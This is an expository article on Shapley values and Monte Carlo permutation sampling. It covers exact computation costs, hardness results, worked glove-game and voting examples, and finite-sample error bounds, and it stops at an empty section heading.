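# Monte Carlo approximation of Shapley values: what sampling saves and what accuracy it loses

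## The Shapley value and the cost of computing it exactly

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance assessment of a player's prospects in a game with many players. Political scientists use it to measure how much power a voter has, and economists use it to share out costs and profits. In machine learning, it divides a model's prediction among the input features, or a model's accuracy among its training data points.

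A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the group's value when they join, taken over every possible joining order. Twenty members can join in more than two quintillion orders, so averaging over all of them is impractical. The usual substitute is a Monte Carlo approximation, which averages over a random sample of orders. This greatly reduces the computation but introduces some error.

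### One average, two formulas

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, define a cooperative game by a finite set N of n players and a value function v. The players may be voters, firms, data points or input features. A coalition S is any subset of the players, including the empty set ∅ and N itself, and v assigns it a number v(S), called its worth. Many authors set v(∅) to zero. In machine learning that is often unnatural, since a model with no input features still makes a default prediction, so v(∅) stays in the formulas below.

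Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in worth when the player joins. It usually depends on who is already there. In the running example of Rozemberczki and colleagues, three players are worth 7, 11 and 14 on their own. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. Player 1 adds 7 when arriving first or second, whoever came before, but only 2 when arriving last. Neither figure is a better measure of player 1's contribution than the other, and the Shapley value is the average over the six possible orders. Player 1 comes last in two of them, so the average is (4 × 7 + 2 × 2)/6 = 32/6, or about 5.33.

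In general, a joining order is a permutation of the n players, and there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 of them. Write P for the set of players ahead of i in a given order. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! joining orders, of ( v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ).

The sum contains a great deal of repetition. Player 1's contribution in the order 2, 3, 1 is the same as in the order 3, 2, 1, because the same two players are present when player 1 walks in and nothing else matters. So one can collect all the orders in which a particular coalition S, with s members, stands ahead of player i. As Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, explain, the members of S can line up before i in s! ways, and the remaining n − s − 1 players can line up after i in (n − s − 1)! ways. Multiplying the two counts gives the number of orders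 that share this marginal contribution, and the average becomes

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

This is the same quantity with the terms grouped. Player i is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 gets a total weight of 1/n, split equally among all coalitions of that size. With 20 players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20. Each coalition of nine other players has a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million, because the 1/20 is divided among 92,378 coalitions of that size.

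### The four properties

The case for averaging over orders is that, as Shapley proved in 1953, it is the only rule for dividing the worth of a game that has all of the following properties.

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N) − v(∅). In any single order the marginal contributions already add up to that amount, since each one starts from the worth at which the last one stopped. The averages therefore do too.
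- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal values.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two.

Voting illustrates the middle two. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. The essay *Voting power*, written after the 2020 American presidential election, imagines a country of three states with 49, 49 and 2 votes and a quota of 51. Any two states can win together and none can win alone, so all three are symmetric and each gets 1/3, including the state with 2 votes. The same essay gives a historical example of a null player. Under the Treaty of Rome, the six founding members of the European Common Market had 4, 4, 4,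 2, 2 and 1 votes, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg had the single vote. Every other member had an even number of votes, so no coalition of them could have exactly 11, which means Luxembourg could never change a decision and its Shapley value was zero.

The proof that only the Shapley value satisfies all four properties starts from simple games. For any non-empty coalition T, take the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains everyone in T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null, so they get zero. Players inside T are symmetric, so efficiency gives each of them 1/|T|. Subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's worth makes any game a weighted sum of these simple games, and linearity then determines its values.

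### The glove game

In a small example game, player A owns a left glove, and players B and C each own a right glove. A single glove is worth nothing and a pair is worth 1, so a coalition is worth 1 if it contains A and at least one of B and C. Wiese, in *Advanced Microeconomics*, gives the general version with any number of owners, in which a coalition is worth the smaller of its number of left gloves and its number of right gloves.

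The three players can join in six orders. In each order, exactly one player completes the pair and has a marginal contribution of 1, and the other two contribute 0.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

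A completes the pair in every order except the two in which A comes first. Another set of lecture slides, *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010), describes the game as a market between left-glove owners and right-glove owners. On that reading, A does well because A's side is scarcer. B and C still get something because A's glove is worthless without one of theirs.

The coalition formula gives the same numbers. A can join the empty coalition (weight 1/3, adding 0), B alone (weight 1/6, adding 1), C alone (weight 1/6, adding 1) or B and C together (weight 1/3, adding 1), for a total of 2/3. The four properties also give these values, without averaging. The glove game equals the game that requires both A and B, plus the game that requires both A and C, minus the game that requires all three players. A's value is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

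### Counting evaluations

The natural unit of computational work is one evaluation, meaning one computation of v(S) for some coalition S. The remaining arithmetic takes little time by comparison. An evaluation is trivial in the glove game, but Rozemberczki and colleagues point out that in machine learning a single one can mean training a model.

Enumerating the six orders of the glove game and evaluating v afresh at every step takes 24 evaluations, counting the empty coalition at the start of each order. Three players form only 2³ = 8 different coalitions, so storing each worth the first time it is computed, or using the coalition formula from the start, reduces the number of evaluations to 8. For n players, enumerating orders without storing worths takes (n + 1) · n! evaluations, while storing them takes 2ⁿ, because each player is either in a coalition or out of it. The same stored worths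 can be used to compute every player's Shapley value.

| Players (n) | Joining orders (n!) | Coalitions (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 |
| 51 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

With 20 players, exact calculation is feasible by going through the coalitions but not by going through the orders. A computer that evaluates a million coalitions a second finishes in about one second, while one that handles a million whole orders a second needs some 77,000 years. Some exact calculations have used the orders anyway. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) report in *Approximating power indices* that computing the exact values of a voting game with 13 players took about an hour on a standard PC. Thirteen players have 6.2 billion orders but only 8,192 coalitions, so the calculation very probably took an hour because it used the permutation formula,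 not because the problem requires that much time.

Storing coalition worths only delays the problem. The American Electoral College has 51 members, the fifty states and the District of Columbia. *Voting power* calculates that they can be arranged in more than 5 × 10⁵¹ different orders, even if states with equal votes are treated as interchangeable. Evaluating every coalition instead would take about 71 years at a million evaluations a second, and storing the worths at eight bytes each would take some 18 petabytes. Slower evaluations make the limit much lower. If each one requires a second of model training, 20 players take 12 days and 30 players take 34 years. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for explaining a model's predictions at about 20 features and calls exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond that.

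### When v is a black box

Whether a better algorithm can use fewer than 2ⁿ evaluations depends on what is known about v. In the black-box setting, nothing is known in advance, and the algorithm can only query the worth of any number of coalitions. Bachrach and colleagues call such a black box a game oracle. This setting fits many practical applications, because a neural network or a simulation returns a number for any input without revealing any structure to exploit.

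For an unrestricted game in this setting, an exact method must evaluate every coalition whose worth it does not already know. Suppose a method computes player i's value without evaluating one such coalition S, and consider a second game that differs only in that v(S) is larger by 1. The method receives the same worths in both games, so it returns the same number. But S has a non-zero weight in the formula for player i, whether or not i belongs to S, so the two exact values differ and the method is wrong in at least one of the games. *Local Shapley* (2026) uses the same argument for a related task, computing coalition worths when valuing training data.

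The argument proves that exact computation requires the worth of every coalition, but the error from skipping one can be tiny. With 20 players, changing the worth of one coalition of ten by 1 changes a member's Shapley value by only about 1/1.8 million. One might therefore hope that a good approximation needs only a few well-chosen coalitions.

Bachrach and colleagues show that approximating the Banzhaf index can take exponentially many evaluations when a method chooses coalitions by a fixed rule. The Banzhaf index is a close relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition the same weight, and they limited the proof to it "for ease of analysis". Any deterministic method that guarantees an error below a certain constant divided by √n needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n evaluations. The proof again compares two games that agree on every coalition the method evaluates, although a certain player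 has no power in one and appreciable power in the other. Because the bound limits how much information a method can gather, it would hold even if P equalled NP, that is, even if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. It does not apply to methods that choose their coalitions at random, as Monte Carlo approximation does.

### Games with a short description

Many games have compact descriptions. A voting game with 51 members, for example, is fully described by 51 vote counts and a quota. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, asked when such a short description allows a short calculation. They saw "something obviously unfair" in a notion of fairness that takes a supercomputer to apply. They also noticed that the question is meaningful only for games with compact descriptions. A full list of coalition worths already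 has 2ⁿ entries, so a method that takes 2ⁿ steps counts as fast relative to that input.

The time needed to compute Shapley values exactly depends on the game. In one example, the players are cities, each stretch of highway between two cities earns a known income, and a coalition is worth the total income of the highways between its members. A city's Shapley value is then half the income of the highways that touch it, so computing the values for all n cities takes on the order of n² steps.

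Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete for weighted majority games, in which a coalition wins if it holds more than half of the total weight. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that involve counting solutions, where any one solution is easy to check. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any problem in this class. A fast method for one would give a fast method for them all, and would also show that P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

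The proof turns a counting problem into a voting game. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10, and the problem is to count the subsets that add up to half of that, 5. The game has one voter for each number, with that number as the voter's weight, and an extra voter with weight 1. The total weight is 11, so a coalition needs 6 to win. The extra voter changes the result only when the voters already present have a total weight of exactly 5, which makes their numbers a solution. Both solutions, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, have two members, and in a five-player game the Shapley formula multiplies a player's contribution to a coalition of two by 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30. The extra voter's Shapley value is therefore 2/30, and dividing it by 1/30 gives the number of solutions. The method works in general because, as Deng and Papadimitriou note, the counting problem stays #P-complete when all solutions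 are the same size. A fast algorithm for computing Shapley values in these games would therefore also count such subsets quickly.

Similar reductions appear in newer applications. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) studies how much each training point is worth in models that predict from the training points closest to a query. When the model's error is the absolute distance from the right answer, counting subsets with a given sum reduces to computing these values. With squared error, just writing down the exact value can take exponentially many bits.

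This kind of hardness concerns the worst case over a class of games, so fast exact methods can still exist for games with structure to exploit. Examples include the highway game, voting games with modest whole-number weights (such as the Electoral College), and models built from decision trees.

Approximating Shapley values can also be hard. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) shows that it is NP-hard in general to approximate every player's Shapley value within a constant factor, no matter how large the factor. Such an estimate must be zero exactly when the true value is zero, and checking whether a value is zero can require searching for a single coalition among exponentially many. A general-purpose method has a better chance of limiting additive error, the absolute difference between the estimate and the exact value.

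## How sampling joining orders works and what it costs

Permutation sampling estimates a player's Shapley value from a random sample of joining orders, much as pollsters estimate a country's average opinion from a random sample of people. Mann and Shapley applied it to the Electoral College in 1960. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and Tejada Cazorla (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed it for cooperative games in general and analysed its complexity and statistical properties. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, call the 2009 algorithm ApproShapley and describe it as the first and so far the simplest method that works on any game.

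### The algorithm

The user chooses a number of orders, m, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Set a running total of zero for every player.
2. Draw a joining order at random, with all n! orders equally likely.
3. Start from the empty coalition and let the players join one at a time in that order. After each arrival, evaluate v and add the change in v to the total of the player who has just arrived.
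4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been m orders.
5. Divide every total by m.

Step 2 can draw an order by shuffling the players, without listing all the orders. A shuffle takes about n operations and makes every order equally likely. The draws are independent, so the same order can come up more than once. The slides *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games* call this sampling "with replacement". Repeats practically never happen with 20 players, but with three players there are only six orders, and a sample of three orders has a four in nine chance of containing a repeat.

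The algorithm works for any kind of game, even if v is a black box, because it uses only the worth of the coalitions it passes through.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Write φ̂ᵢ for the estimate of player i's value, and P for the players ahead of i in a drawn order. The proof takes two lines:

- Each order has probability 1/n!, so the expected value of v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) in one draw is (1/n!) × the sum of i's marginal contributions over all n! orders, which is φᵢ.
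- φ̂ᵢ is the average of m such draws, so its expected value is (1/m) × mφᵢ = φᵢ.

The argument holds for any m, even m = 1, because the chance of drawing each marginal contribution equals its weight in the exact average. The same idea extends to other quantities. Castro Cantalejo and colleagues offer their method for any semivalue, which is a value that weights marginal contributions by coalition size alone, such as the Banzhaf index. *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure* (Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to measure how much more two players contribute jointly than separately.

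### Three orders of the glove game

Suppose we randomly draw the orders ABC, BCA and CAB in the glove game. Player A owns the only left glove, so the worth rises from 0 to 1 once the group includes A and either B or C.

| Drawn order | Worth after each arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
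| Estimate | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Exact value | | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The estimate for A happens to be exact. B gets twice the exact value and C gets nothing, although the two own identical gloves.

The proof still holds because it concerns the average over many repeated samples. No single sample of three orders can give B its exact value of 1/6. B adds either 0 or 1 in each order, so the estimate must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The estimate is 0 in 125 of the 216 equally likely samples, 1/3 in 75, 2/3 in 15 and 1 in the remaining one. The average of all 216 estimates is exactly 1/6.

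### Evaluations per order

Mitchell and colleagues count n + 1 evaluations for each joining order of n players, including one for the empty coalition. These give a marginal contribution for every player, because the worth after one player joins is also the worth before the next one does. Evaluating the coalitions with and without each player separately would take 2n evaluations. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* that using the same orders for every player does not weaken the error bound for any single player.

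One more saving is available. Every order starts at the empty coalition and ends at the full one, so these two need evaluating only once. That leaves n − 1 new evaluations per order, and m orders need at most

m(n − 1) + 2

evaluations. The open-source Python library shapiq implements the algorithm this way. In the documentation's example for shapiq's *PermutationSamplingSV*, there are eight players and a budget of 200 evaluations. The budget pays for 28 orders at seven evaluations each, plus the two shared ones, for a total of 198.

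The estimates in that example are exact, partly by luck. Six of the eight players add a fixed amount whoever else is present, so any sample gives their exact values. The other two create an extra 0.5 when both are present, and whichever of them arrives second gets the credit. Each must have arrived second in exactly 14 of the 28 orders, which had about a 15% chance of happening. Evaluating all 256 coalitions would have guaranteed the exact values with 58 more evaluations.

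### When sampling is cheaper

Exact calculation takes 2ⁿ evaluations, so sampling m orders saves evaluations only when m(n − 1) + 2 is less than 2ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the largest number of orders that can be sampled without using more evaluations than exact calculation.

| Players (n) | Evaluations for exact values | Evaluations for 1,000 orders | Orders at which the costs meet |
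|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2,002 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,002 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,002 | 113 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 19,002 | about 55,000 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 29,002 | about 37 million |
| 51 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 50,002 | about 4.5 × 10¹³ |

Sampling 1,000 joining orders takes more computation than calculating the exact Shapley values for games with up to 13 players. With 20 players, it takes less than a fiftieth as much.

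So sampling is not worthwhile in small games. *CASI* (2026), a method for dividing credit among the retrieval actions of an AI agent, has five players by default, so it evaluates all 31 non-empty coalitions and samples only for larger sets. *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025) likewise uses exact values for networks of up to 15 players. *Confounder Analysis in Measuring Representation in Product Funnels* (2022) suggests sampling for more than about six players, but that threshold seems too low. Seven players form 128 coalitions, and 128 evaluations cover only 21 random orders. The paper's algorithm is even less efficient because it estimates one player at a time with two evaluations per order, so 128 evaluations give each player only nine orders.

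The count of m(n − 1) + 2 evaluations is an upper limit because different orders often pass through the same coalitions. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing each worth for this reason. Repeats are most common among very small and very large coalitions. With ten players, for example, every order begins with one of ten single-member coalitions. At the break-even point of 113 orders, the orders pass through 1,017 coalitions between the empty and the full one, but on average only about 516 of them are different. Storing the worths therefore roughly halves the number of evaluations at that point, and it ensures that sampling never needs more than 2ⁿ evaluations.

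Plain sampling does not always make full use of its evaluations. The three orders of the glove game require 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 evaluations, which cover all eight coalitions and are therefore enough to compute the exact values with the coalition formula. Averaging over the three orders instead gives B and C the wrong values, because it weights each worth according to which orders were drawn. In a game this small, a sensible program would check whether it already has every worth before reporting an estimate.

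### What one evaluation costs

The total computing time is roughly the number of evaluations multiplied by the time each one takes. Sampling reduces only the number. If every evaluation in a game takes the same time, the break-even points between sampling and exact calculation depend only on the number of evaluations, so they are the same for a voting game as for a game that involves training models. The time per evaluation still affects whether either method is practical.

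In the Electoral College, an evaluation only adds up votes. At a million evaluations a second, sampling 1,000 orders takes about a twentieth of a second, while exact calculation takes 71 years. With 30 training data points and one second of training per evaluation, sampling 1,000 orders takes about eight hours instead of 34 years. If each evaluation takes an hour of training, sampling takes more than three years. This is the same proportional saving over exact calculation, but it is of little practical use.

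*Approximating the Shapley Value and Shapley Interactions* (Kolpaczki, 2025) gives further reasons for counting evaluations instead of measuring running time. Running time depends on the programming language, the hardware and how carefully someone wrote the code, so a comparison can favor a well-engineered program over a better method. Sometimes the limit is money rather than time, as when a company charges for every query to a model on its servers.

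Successive coalitions in an order differ by a single player, so a program can often update the previous result instead of starting again. This saves time without changing the number of evaluations. In a voting game, the program keeps a running total and adds one number per arrival, which takes n additions per order instead of the roughly n²/2 needed to add up every coalition from scratch. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) uses the same idea in a game whose players are points in a summary of a dataset's shape. Evaluating a coalition there involves sorting its members' values at many positions. Re-sorting at every step makes the time for one order grow slightly faster than n², while keeping only a fixed number of the largest values up to date makes it grow in proportion to n.

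### What "polynomial" means

Castro Cantalejo and colleagues call their method polynomial, and Rozemberczki and colleagues describe it as running in linear time. Both descriptions are consistent with the hardness results for exact computation, because the method returns an estimate. For a fixed m, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to n, but a fixed m does not guarantee a fixed accuracy.

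Sampling reaches a chosen accuracy in time polynomial in n if each evaluation takes polynomial time and the number of orders needed grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

In some games, even one coalition's value is slow to compute. Suppose n customers share the cost of a delivery van, and a coalition's cost is the length of the shortest route that visits all its members. Finding that route is the travelling salesman problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Sampling m joining orders still cuts the number of routes to compute from 2ⁿ to about mn, but each one may take exponential time.

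*Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) describes a case that meets both requirements. A coalition's worth is the greatest total welfare its members can reach by dividing some resources. The paper assumes that a polynomial-time method, such as convex programming, can compute this worth. A polynomial number of sampled orders is then enough to estimate every player's value to within a small chosen factor, because each player arrives first in 1/n of the orders, where n is the number of players, and then contributes the full amount that the resources are worth to them. No player's exact value can therefore be vanishingly small compared with the contributions in the sample.

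Polynomial growth can still mean a lot of computation. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), the players are n training data points, and the number of orders that suffices for a fixed overall error grows roughly as n log n. Each order takes about n evaluations, and each evaluation requires training a model, so the number of models to train grows roughly as n² log n.

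Whether a polynomial number of orders is enough also depends on the measure of accuracy. In *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues study relative error, the error as a fraction of the exact value. They state that a number of orders proportional to n² is enough for games in which extra players never lower a coalition's worth and a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Their original proof contained a mistake, and they credit Sasan Maleki's 2015 doctoral thesis with a correct proof of a version of the theorem.

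They also prove that the guarantee is impossible unless both conditions hold, because whether a value is zero can again depend on a single coalition. One of their examples has 20 players. A coalition is worth 1 if it has more than ten members, or if it has exactly ten and player i is not among them. All other coalitions are worth 0, so player i is a null player. Lowering the worth of one ten-member coalition without player i from 1 to 0 raises player i's exact value from 0 to 1/1,847,560.

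That is also the probability that a random order places exactly those ten players ahead of i. A sample of 10,000 orders misses the coalition more than 99% of the time. When it does, the estimate is zero, with an additive error of less than one in a million but a relative error of 100%. Each additional player roughly doubles the number of orders needed to find the coalition. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that in the black-box setting no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can reliably distinguish such pairs of games.

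## What is proved about the size of the error

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the exact value. In the glove game, a sample of three orders gave one right-glove owner twice the exact value and the other nothing. The likely size of such errors depends on the number of orders sampled and on how much a player's marginal contribution varies between orders.

### The square-root law

Let s² be the variance of player i's marginal contribution, meaning its average squared distance from the exact value φᵢ over all n! joining orders. The sampled orders are independent, so the sum of m contributions has a variance of m × s². The estimate divides that sum by m, which divides the variance by m²:

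Var(φ̂ᵢ) = m s²/m² = s²/m.

The square root of this, s/√m, is the standard error. In the glove game, B adds 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so s² is 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36. With three orders the standard error is √(5/108), or about 0.22, which is more than B's exact value of 0.17.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders, and each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many. The formula does not include the number of players, so a game with a thousand players needs no more orders than a game with ten if the marginal contributions vary equally, although each order takes more evaluations.

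Liben-Nowell and colleagues report that Bachrach and colleagues found the same 1/√m error for games in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1, and that their lower bounds show that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can do much better in general.

### Three rules for the number of orders

The standard error describes a typical error. A user who wants a guarantee chooses a tolerable error e and a failure probability d, then samples enough orders that the chance of an error of e or more is at most d. Three rules give the number of orders, m, and they differ in what the user must know about the game.

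The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. Castro Cantalejo and colleagues used it in their 2009 analysis. On a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard errors of the mean, so for d = 0.05 the rule is

m ≥ 1.96² × s²/e².

Other failure probabilities replace 1.96 with another multiplier.

Chebyshev's inequality also uses the variance, but makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the estimate missed by e or more with a probability above d, its average squared error would be greater than d × e². That average is s²/m, so a large enough m rules this out:

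m ≥ s²/(d e²).

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range r instead, which is the gap between a player's largest and smallest possible marginal contributions. It limits the probability of an error of e or more to 2 exp(−2me²/r²), and setting this equal to d gives

m ≥ r² ln(2/d)/(2e²).

The range r is often easier to find than the variance. A voter in a yes-or-no election adds either 0 or 1, so r is 1. If a coalition's worth is a model's accuracy, a data point can add anything from −1 to 1, so r is 2 and the rule requires four times as many orders.

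Maleki and colleagues derived the Chebyshev and Hoeffding rules for general games in 2013, after others had applied the two inequalities to special classes of games. Solving the Hoeffding rule for e gives r × √(ln(2/d)/(2m)), so the error shrinks in proportion to r/√m. The paper's text gives the error as O(r/m), which would mean that doubling the number of orders halves it. This is evidently a slip, since a later formula in the same paper, for sampling separately from groups of coalitions, has the correct square root.

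The slip affects how Maleki and colleagues compare this bound with a second one, of order √(r/m), for players whose largest contributions far exceed their average one. They say the second bound grows more slowly with r but shrinks more slowly as m grows. With the correct rate, both bounds shrink equally fast. The second bound's constants are unspecified, however, so it cannot be used to calculate the m needed for a given error.

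All three rules assume that v returns the exact worth of every coalition, so noise in v itself adds a further error.

### Covering every player at once

Each rule so far limits the chance of a large error for one player. If that chance is 5% for each of 51 players, a sample could easily produce a large error for at least one of them.

The usual remedy is to apply the same rule with d/n in place of d, where n is the number of players. Each player then has a failure probability of at most d/n. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any player fails is at most n × d/n = d. This holds even though all players share the same sampled orders, because the union bound does not require the events to be independent.

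Covering all n players multiplies Chebyshev's m by n, because m is proportional to 1/d. In Hoeffding's rule, d is inside a logarithm, so ln(2/d) only rises to ln(2n/d). Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games*, work through this proof for voting games. With d = 0.05, Hoeffding's rule requires fewer than five times as many orders for a million voters as for one.

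### An election with 51 equal voters

Suppose 51 people have one vote each and a proposal needs 26 votes to pass. In any joining order, the 26th voter is pivotal, because their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Every voter is equally likely to be 26th, so each has an exact Shapley value of 1/51, or about 0.0196. A voter's marginal contribution is 1 if they are pivotal and 0 otherwise, so it has a range of 1 and a variance of 1/51 × 50/51, or about 0.0192.

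The table gives the number of orders that each rule asks for with d = 0.05.

| Rule | Error of 0.01, one voter | Error of 0.01, all 51 voters | Relative error of 5%, one voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 739 | about 2,090 | about 76,800 |
| Chebyshev | 3,845 | about 196,000 | 400,000 |
| Hoeffding | 18,445 | about 38,100 | about 1.9 million |

An error of 0.01 is about half of each voter's value, so an estimate anywhere between 0.0096 and 0.0296 meets the target. In the last column, the target is an error of at most 5% of the exact value, or about 0.00098. That is 10.2 times as strict, so by the square-root law it takes about 104 times as many orders.

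Chebyshev's rule needs fewer orders than Hoeffding's for one voter because the voter's contribution is almost always 0, so its variance is small for its range. A user who knew only that the range is 1 would have to assume the largest possible variance, 1/4, and Chebyshev's rule would then require 50,000 orders, far more than Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's rule also needs fewer orders when the failure probability has to be very small, as in the column for all 51 voters.

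Whether these differences matter depends on how long each evaluation takes. Each order requires 50 new evaluations here. A computer that adds up votes a million times a second finishes 1.9 million orders in about a minute and a half. If each evaluation took one second, 739 orders would take about ten hours, 76,800 orders about 44 days, and 1.9 million orders about three years.

Ushioda and colleagues also bound the total error across all voters. Half the sum of the absolute errors is the share of total power that the estimates assign to the wrong voters. Their bound requires (n ln 2 + ln(1/d))/(2e²) orders to keep this share below e, so here the number of orders grows linearly with n. With 51 voters, the bound requires about 7,700 orders to keep the share below 5%.

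Knowing the voting weights can reduce the number of orders needed. If a voter is pivotal in some order, swapping that voter with a heavier one makes the heavier voter pivotal. Ushioda and colleagues use this fact to split the credit for each order equally among a group of the heaviest voters, instead of giving it all to the pivotal one. The number of orders needed to bound every voter's error then no longer depends on n. For an error of 0.01 it is about 19,100, half of Hoeffding's figure for 51 voters. With equal weights, the method divides the credit among all 51 voters, so a single order gives the exact values. The method requires knowing which voters are heavier, so it can't be used when v is a black box.

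### The dispute over the normal approximation

The normal approximation requires by far the fewest orders, but Maleki and colleagues argue that it guarantees nothing, because the central limit theorem describes what happens as the number of draws goes to infinity. For a finite sample, the distance between the true distribution of the estimate and a normal distribution depends on the distribution of the marginal contributions, which could be almost anything in a general game. Maleki and colleagues conclude that the resulting error is impossible to quantify in practice, and that ignoring it makes the bound inaccurate. The survey by Rozemberczki and colleagues likewise describes the 2009 bounds as asymptotic and the 2013 bounds as valid for finite samples.

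Maleki and colleagues are right that the normal rule is not a proof for any particular m, but "unquantifiable" is too strong. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the distance from the bell curve for a finite sample. They mention it but set it aside on the grounds that it needs strong assumptions. For independent draws, its main requirement is that the average cubed distance from the mean be finite, which holds for every game with finitely many players because there are only finitely many orders. If the user knows the variance s² and the range r, the theorem implies that the true probability of the estimate falling below any given value differs from the normal one by at most r/(2s√m).

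That limit is rather loose. For one of the 51 voters, with 739 orders, it is about 0.13 for each tail, so the theorem guarantees only that the failure probability is below about 32%, compared with the 5% given by the normal rule. With 76,800 orders, the guaranteed bound falls to about 8%.

In this example, the exact probability of a given error is easy to calculate because the number of times a voter is pivotal in m orders follows a binomial distribution. With the 739 orders given by the normal rule, the estimate is off by 0.01 or more with a probability of 6.1%, slightly above the intended limit. With 800 orders, the probability falls to 4.0%. Chebyshev's rule requires nearly five times as many orders as this, and Hoeffding's 23 times as many, because they must hold for every distribution with the same variance or range, respectively.

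Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the range, and it holds for every finite m. Here it requires about 1,660 orders, roughly twice as many as are needed to estimate the voter's Shapley value.

The normal approximation is riskier when the user has to estimate the variance from the same sample. If a voter is pivotal in one order in a thousand, about 37% of samples of 1,000 orders will contain no order in which that voter is pivotal. The estimated value and the estimated variance are then both zero, so the result looks certain. Hoeffding's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use the observed variance.

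### Why relative accuracy is harder

For a relative error of f, such as 0.05 for 5%, the tolerable error e is f × φᵢ. Putting this into Hoeffding's rule gives

m ≥ (r/φᵢ)² × ln(2/d)/(2f²).

The rule needs more orders as the exact value φᵢ gets smaller relative to the range. The user does not know φᵢ in advance, so a guarantee requires a lower limit on it.

In a voting game, the accuracy of an estimate depends mainly on how often the voter is pivotal in the sample. By the normal rule, a relative error of 5% requires about 1,500 orders in which the voter is pivotal. A voter with a value of 1/51 is pivotal once in every 51 orders on average, so the estimate requires the 76,800 sampled orders shown in the table. For a voter with a value of 1/1,000, it requires about 1.5 million. An additive guarantee does not ensure a small relative error, because it allows an estimate of zero for any voter whose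 value is below e. In *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games*, Jimbo and Matsui (2026) therefore regard additive bounds as inadequate when values vary widely across players or games.

Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues (2007) note in *Computational Complexity of Weighted Threshold Games* that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a voter's Shapley value in a weighted voting game within any constant factor.

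As in general games, such an approximation would have to distinguish zero values from positive ones. In the voting game built from a list of numbers, the extra voter's value is zero only when no subset adds up to half the total. The approximation would therefore show whether the list can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. A fast randomized method that achieved the approximation with high probability would also solve this problem with high probability.

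### Games with a relative guarantee

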